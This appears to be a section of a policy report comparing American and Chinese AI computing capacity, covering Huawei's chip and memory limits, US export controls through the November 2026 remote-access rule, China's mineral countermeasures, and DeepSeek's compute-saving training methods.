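China's technology companies are also investing heavily, but on a smaller scale. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion in 2026, compared with $764 billion for the four American companies and Oracle. Some estimates show Chinese spending growing slightly faster, by more than 80% a year. However, AI sales do less to support that spending than in the United States. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

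Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, but Chinese governments also invest through public "guidance funds". Beijing also directs data-centre construction through a programme called East Data, West Computing. Its target for 2025 was a national computing capacity of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second), according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

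Electricity is China's clearest advantage. In his article on the chip market, Heffernan writes that China added more than eight times as much new generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and he expects energy to decide the contest. For now, his own estimate suggests that chip supply is the bottleneck, since the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

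Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how China makes up for weaker chips by using more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, about 18% of Colossus 2's, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of Colossus 2's compute. Horinger therefore uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing power. China can supply the extra electricity, because even at Horinger's rate, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts.

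Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, counts as about half an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range.

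Both the processors and the memory hold Huawei back. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does with the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it would need to catch up. SMIC also discards more of its output. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26% of SMIC's output at this level works, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

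Defects fall roughly evenly across a silicon wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. Huawei has responded by shrinking the two processor pieces in each package from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. If a larger piece had a 26% chance of being free of defects, a smaller one would have a chance of about 44% (0.26 raised to the power 400/665). The smaller size gives Huawei more working pieces from each wafer, but each piece does less computing.

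Memory is the tighter constraint in 2026. In Epoch AI's central estimate, only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

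CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing a more advanced type of HBM in small quantities. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter more than the shortage of memory. Buyers of those processors also have to cope with immature software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

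State support can slow Chinese AI companies as well as help them. Regulators have told new data centres that received any state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters. The rule guarantees customers for Huawei and may improve Huawei's products over time, but until then it leaves AI companies with weaker hardware.

### Why the national totals conflict

Published comparisons range from a ninefold American advantage to a Chinese lead, mainly because they count different things.

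| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Total compute for all AI uses, 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI | AI compute supplied since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |
| Parrack | AI compute for research and deployment, 2026 | not given | not given | about 9 |

These three figures are closer than they look. Parrack's figure covers compute for every purpose, since he divides it between research and deployment. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, he writes, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5). Epoch AI's ratio of seven covers several years of supply, and the American share has risen from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the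 Week*. If China's share stayed near 10%, the ratio for the first half of 2026 would be about eight.

Smuggling can change the ratio just as much. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Leaving those chips out would raise a ratio of seven to almost eleven. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that the China category in Epoch AI's ownership data excludes them. Renting also complicates the count, because chips that a Chinese company rents from an American owner in Malaysia are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

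Figures for the gap between individual laboratories vary even more. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, while IFP puts the ratio between the two countries' top laboratories at sixteen. The ratio depends heavily on which companies one compares and how much of each company's compute goes to its AI researchers, which outsiders have to estimate. By the square-root rule, 3.5 times the compute makes research about twice as fast, and sixteen times the compute makes it four times as fast.

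The figures that put China ahead come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite a CAICT white paper that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. They treat this as a measure of all computing equipment meant for AI, but they don't explain which chips CAICT included or how it converted their capacity to a common unit.

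The unit could account for some of the difference. The East Data, West Computing target is in 32-bit operations, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit ones. AI chips get most of their speed from working with short numbers, so a 32-bit total gives more weight to older and general-purpose machines. If CAICT also counts 32-bit operations, its method favours the country with more of those machines. Counting chips would not produce a Chinese lead, since Epoch AI puts China's share at 18% by number. CAICT must therefore either include a lot of hardware besides leading AI chips or leave out much of the American stock. Its figure may fairly describe general computing infrastructure, but it is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model.

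H100-equivalents also have weaknesses, because they ignore memory and software. Epoch AI has built a separate index of how many long, multi-step AI tasks a chip could serve at once. The world's AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold on this index in the year to mid-2026, but only 2.6-fold by peak speed, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for nearly three quarters of capacity on the index but only half of total peak speed. Since most of these chips are outside China, the American advantage in running AI agents is probably larger than seven or nine to one. The index is theoretical, however, and when Epoch AI checked it on the model Kimi K3, a leading Blackwell chip handled only about half the predicted work.

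The best-supported estimate is that the United States has seven to nine times as much computing capacity as China for developing and running frontier models. That is close to the ratio of American to Chinese capital spending, about 7.5. Lower investment by Chinese companies may explain the gap in compute, but causation could also run the other way, since a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less to spend money on.

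### Firms and the state

Most of the American build-out is due to firms and markets. Private companies chose the sites, ordered the chips and raised the money. Their spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, even though the state with the most prominent building boom had paused approvals. Microsoft lowered its forecast because suppliers delivered late. Tax breaks have helped some projects, including Abilene, but no good estimate exists of how much investment would have gone ahead without them.

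Governments have more influence over electricity supply than over spending. Texas already requires large users to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. Such rules deter speculative projects and may speed up serious ones by shortening the queue for grid connections, but they also raise costs. If the power shortfall approaches Morgan Stanley's figure, permits and grid connections will limit the American pace much more in 2028 than they did in 2026.

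The effect of tariffs is harder to judge. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 notes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), so an American tariff on them would make nearly every new data centre more expensive. The American share of new compute still rose in 2025 and again in early 2026. Trade policy did not stop the build-out, but rising imports don't show whether companies would have bought more under a different policy.

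## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

China's shortage of advanced chips is partly the result of American policy. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Foreign sellers need one too if their chips depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these export controls and decides on the licences. It has tightened the rules several times, usually to close a gap that companies had found. But in 2025 the Trump administration loosened its policy twice to let Nvidia sell to China again.

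The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a notice that its October 2022 and October 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider effort to deny Chinese companies the compute for frontier models, whether military or civilian.

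### The performance limit

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Most AI chips can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the TPP comes out about the same either way. The main limit has been 4,800 since 2022. Nvidia's published speeds give these results:

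| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.49 times |

Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high for the H100 and H200, but the chips reach them only when they can skip half the calculations. An estimate in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* supports the lower figure, equating 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each.

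The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by lowering that speed in two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the speed criterion and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP is about 1% below 2,400, the level at which a lower tier of restrictions begins for chips of its performance density.

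TPP does not measure memory speed. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so a chip with fast memory can be good at serving users even if it is poor at training. This is why the H20 was valuable enough to dispute, although its TPP was less than a third of the Huawei Ascend 950's (about 8,000, if that chip counts as half an H100).

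### From chips to memory to a worldwide rule

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

A month later, a week before it left office, the administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Eighteen allies would have had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. A company from one of those countries could have bought more, up to about 320,000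 advanced chips in two years, if it passed an American security review. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, would have needed no licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips could accumulate in places where Chinese companies might rent or smuggle them. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports, and argued that it would do nothing for American security. Other companies and allied governments protested too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS took another eighteen months to repeal it.

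### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration changed its mind and promised the licences. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips in China. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip.

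In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession because the H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. BIS implemented it in a January 2026 rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Sales to China must not reduce the supply for American customers, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many chips as it sells for use in the United States. Each shipment must first go to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country.

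Huang had lobbied for the sales for months, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The administration continued to ban the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia had asked for permission to sell Blackwell too, without success.

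### Why few H200s reached China

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. The sales figure covered the whole Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H20 and H100.

Beijing was a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than American licensing. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

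The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for all 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of their usual price. Nvidia must have sold most of the chips in Hong Kong in another quarter, or not yet counted them as sales.

If the number is right, Beijing gave up a lot of computing power. An H200 counts as one H100 in raw speed, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so admitting these chips would have added about 30%. By the square-root rule for research speed, that would have made Chinese research about 14% faster, generously assuming that laboratories got their share. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to guarantee Huawei and other domestic suppliers a market. It could also be holding the chips back to bargain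 with, and nothing published rules that out. It did admit small quantities, which suggests it is rationing the chips rather than banning them completely.

Nvidia itself has been withholding licensed Hopper chips from China since November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that shipments had stopped and that the company expected no such sales in the current quarter. She gave no reason. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Pressure Pays off as NVIDIA Reinstates Jensen Huang*, Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of spying for China, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The spying allegation is unproven, and Beijing denies it. One market analyst told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to be trying to reassure regulators, CBS News reports. That is plausible,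 but Nvidia also had few sales to lose, because Beijing was already blocking most of the deliveries.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have had several ways around the controls. One is to stockpile before a new rule takes effect, as Huawei did with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This delays a control's effect only until the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen to Huawei this year.

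Smuggling has lasted longer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Chinese research would be about 18% slower without them by the square-root rule, or between 8% and more than 50% slower across Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang To Face House Interview After Nvidia Reinstatement, Lawmakers Say* reports that Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation over exports to China.

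Technical evidence also suggests that Chinese developers have used banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips. Even if the study is right, such patterns can show only what kind of chip a developer used, not whether the chip was in China or in a data centre abroad.

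Chinese companies could rent AI chips abroad that they could not import. The controls restricted the sale of chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies could still use chips remotely if someone else owned them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He did not say how many AI chips that capacity held.

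More recently, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reports. The lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's annual licensed sales to China at last quarter's rate. As a measure of renting, the forecast is too high, because some of the loss would come from buyers who have no Chinese customers but fail to get a licence. Even so, renting was probably a much more important source of new American chips for Chinese companies in 2026 than the licensed sales that got most of the attention.

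### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on foreign data centres on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, with a deadline of 19 January 2027. It has three main parts and also repeals the diffusion rule.

The most important part covers data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence.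 Data centres that share computing work are counted together towards the limit. The limit also applies to chips already abroad, so an owner that later rents more than this amount to a Chinese customer needs a licence too.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the seller counts as knowing that the use is prohibited, which makes it risky to sell without asking.

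A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore still bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but the limit on what it may provide to Chinese customers still applies. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company involved has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

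The third part concerns manufacturing. Chipmakers must treat an advanced chip as a restricted AI chip unless they can show that it isn't one, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a listed country. Without these requirements, a Chinese company could get a foreign factory to make its AI chips by describing them as something else.

How much the rule restricts Chinese companies will depend on details that are still open. BIS will review licence applications case by case (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so it could approve many or almost none. A Chinese company might also rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate data centres. That could work for serving users, but a large training run needs chips that work closely together, and connecting the sites would make them count as one. Commercial recommender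 systems, which choose what people see on a shopping site or social network, are exempt if the operator files for the exemption and uses the chips for nothing else. Inspectors will find the second condition hard to check because the same chips could run a language model.

Kress said that the rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue because demand for its newest chips exceeds supply. If she is right, most of the chips that Chinese companies would have rented will go to other customers, often American companies, which buy most of Nvidia's output. The rule would then widen the difference in compute by increasing what American companies have as well as reducing what Chinese companies can rent.

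### Who pushed for what

Chinese companies' use of rented chips was public knowledge by January 2025, but the rule on it came almost two years later. Strategic competition can explain why Washington wanted such a rule but not the delay, which had more to do with corporate lobbying and a dispute inside the Trump administration.

Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule and won both reversals of 2025. Anthropic lobbied for stricter controls, supporting the diffusion rule and asking for lower limits on what countries in the middle group could buy without a licence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that access to millions of chips would decide whether China could match the most advanced American AI. The company returned to the competition between the US and China in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028. Both companies' views fit their business interests, since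 Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that would use them.

The split in the administration was unusually open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally presents its rules as its own work, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by delays at the Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, in restricting certain Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Politico reported that Bessent had pushed the rule through. Taiwanese political scientist James Chen told CNA that the affair looked more like an internal power struggle than a confrontation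 with China.

Trump has wavered on export controls. According to American media, he let the rule be issued two days before he flew to Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping but postponed tougher limits. He also told Fox News that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

Members of Congress from both parties want stricter controls. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Lutnick of undermining national security by failing to act, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Three Republican committee chairmen in the House called Huang to interviews on 1 and 2 December about alleged smuggling. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Democrats won both chambers in November,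 and Elizabeth Warren, due to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, wants new export-control laws. If Congress passes one, it will be harder for a president to reverse the policy than it was for Trump in 2025.

### China's minerals

Beijing said on 17 November that the new rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as promising countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way". The ministry did not specify the countermeasures, but its past responses have restricted mineral exports.

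In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. Most observers took this as retaliation for the Biden administration's new chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, satellites and weapons.

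China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff dispute. That September the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded in October with much broader rare-earth controls. Both governments shelved the September and October measures in a truce that autumn. The American extension had lasted only weeks, which is the best evidence that minerals give China leverage over US export controls.

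So far China has not used that leverage against the November rule. On 24 November, a week after its threat, the commerce ministry extended the suspension of its minerals export ban to 27 January 2027. Its pause on the broader rare-earth controls runs until 10 January, when the trade truce also expires. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has only suspended the ban and has kept its system of controls. Exporters still need a general licence and may not sell to American military users.

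Because the deadlines are so short, Beijing can respond quickly if Washington goes further. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China. The risk of retaliation therefore limits how far the American government can tighten the controls, and the most effective measures may also be the most likely to provoke it.

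### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters say the controls leave Chinese laboratories with less compute, so the laboratories train smaller models and run fewer experiments. Opponents say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually be beyond American control. Both claims could be true at different times.

The case that export controls are now slowing China's AI progress is fairly strong. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, even though Beijing would prefer them to buy Huawei's. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Executives usually play down such problems in public, so his statement is some evidence of a slowdown, although he may have hoped to influence the licensing decisions. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times said the curbs would not stop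 China's steady progress in AI, but gave no figures.

The size of the slowdown is much less certain. Chinese technology companies spend far less than American ones, so at current budgets they would still have less compute if the controls were lifted. A cut in compute also slows research by a smaller proportion, and Chinese developers can make up some of the difference by distilling American models. The controls probably add to a lag that would exist without them, but nobody has a good estimate of how many months they add.

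Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers, as Huang argues, depends on what limits their output. Huawei is short of memory and working processors, not of customers. If it already sells every AI chip it can make, a ban on Nvidia's chips cannot raise its output this year, and selling China more H200s would not reduce it. A guaranteed market may still encourage investment that increases output later. But Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, which suggests that it will protect that market whatever the American rules are. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers, in which case reversing those bans did not undo the damage.

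The controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM work against the effect Huang describes, because they limit how many chips Chinese companies can make even if demand is high. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that Huawei will remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2028. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. People who expect the decisive advances in AI before 2028 have good reason to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry afterwards, much more than people who expect a contest lasting decades.

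The November rule could provide better evidence than any earlier rule on whether chip supply limits Chinese AI companies. From 17 February 2027, they will lose most of their rented compute unless BIS grants licences. If chip supply does limit them, those that relied most on foreign data centres, such as ByteDance, should fall behind Chinese rivals that use chips at home. This comparison is more informative than the gap with the United States, which new limits on distillation could also widen. The effect would take some months to appear in released models and should be clearest in work that needs a lot of post-training, such as long programming tasks.

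Testing whether the controls sped up China's domestic chip industry requires a comparison with chips that the United States never restricted. If Chinese companies replace unrestricted foreign chips, such as the simpler ones in cars and appliances, as fast as they replace AI chips, the cause is probably Beijing's industrial policy, which would have continued without the controls. If they replace AI chips much faster, the controls probably sped up the industry that now competes with Nvidia. Beijing could also settle part of the question by letting the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. If Huawei's orders then stayed the same, Huang's case for selling would be much weaker.

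## DeepSeek and the other Chinese open-weight laboratories

Chinese laboratories stay within months of the American frontier with a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, is the best-documented example because it publishes its models with detailed reports on how it built them. Its engineers save compute at almost every step. But DeepSeek has probably also used restricted American chips, and American companies accuse it of copying from their models.

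### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). In this design, called a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighteenth of what the same network would have needed if it used all its parameters for every token. The real saving in computation was smaller, because the full network would also have been more capable.

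DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training V3 with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and can be processed about twice as fast. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, so that the model learned more from the same text.

The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between chips for every token. Nvidia had given V3's H800 chips slow connections to comply with the 2022 export controls. DeepSeek's engineers therefore arranged the work so that the chips compute while data is in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on a later model, states that this can hide the delay completely if a chip's speed divided by the speed of its connections is no more than 6,144 operations per byte. A chip as fast as the H100 would need connections of about 320 gigabytes a second. The 2022 rule applied only to chips with connections of at least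 600 gigabytes a second, so a limit on connection speed alone does little to hold back a model designed this way.

R1 got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. The usual method needs a second large network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, replaces that network with an average. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's score counts relative to the group:

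advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this to be the cost of catching up with American laboratories, and in January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

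The sum covers only V3's official training run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The sum also omits salaries, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the chips needed to serve users.

Pricing a training run by the hour also hides how much money a laboratory needs if it buys its chips. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) reports an estimate that the clusters behind some recent Chinese models cost $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 a chip. Buying 4,000 such chips would cost $280 million, but renting them for two and a half months at an illustrative $4 per chip per hour would cost only about $29 million. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with an American company's capital spending therefore compares the cost of renting chips for one run with the cost of buying them.

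### DeepSeek V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its pre-training took about three times as much computation as V3's. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months.

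Most of V4's new efficiency gains are on long texts. To write each token, a model uses stored data about the earlier ones, known as the key-value cache. Longer texts need a larger cache and more computation to search it, which makes long tasks expensive. V4 merges neighbouring entries in the cache. Some layers then search only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge far more heavily and search all the merged entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

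V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. DeepSeek (2026) says that the model's cache takes a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation's. Huawei is short of this memory, so the saving matters more in China than in the United States.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) describes similar work at other Chinese laboratories. Moonshot and Alibaba compress their models to 4-bit numbers, although some research finds that this can make a model worse. American companies also pursue such methods, but Chan thinks that Chinese laboratories put more of their effort into efficiency, largely out of necessity.

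### Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi

DeepSeek's Chinese rivals have copied its methods and at times overtaken it. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, an earlier technique that searches only part of the cache, and has released its GLM-5 series with open weights.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any DeepSeek model, and uses 104 billion of them per token. Moonshot offered it through its own service in October 2026 and published the weights in November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In the company's own tests, it scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of command-line work and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, which is independent, ranks it far below the best American model, so the company's scores probably overstate its ability.

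*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Xiaomi, better known for phones and cars, built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the previous version's base model and improved it through much more reinforcement learning. In October, MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. A company can therefore reach the front of the open-weight field, at least for one generation, without paying for a new pre-training run.

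### Which chips trained the models

Huawei said DeepSeek used its chips for some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them. The best evidence on that question comes from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, whose study found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

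Before training starts, software fills a model's parameters with random numbers. These depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how many processing units the chip has. Training leaves some of the numbers almost unchanged, so DePue could search for the combination of seed and chip that reproduces them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue tried about six trillion combinations. For the smaller V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows he tested, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. He also checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was right each time.

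| Company | Recent model | Terms of release | Traces in its newest model studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | Open weights | Blackwell |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights, conditions for large businesses | Blackwell |
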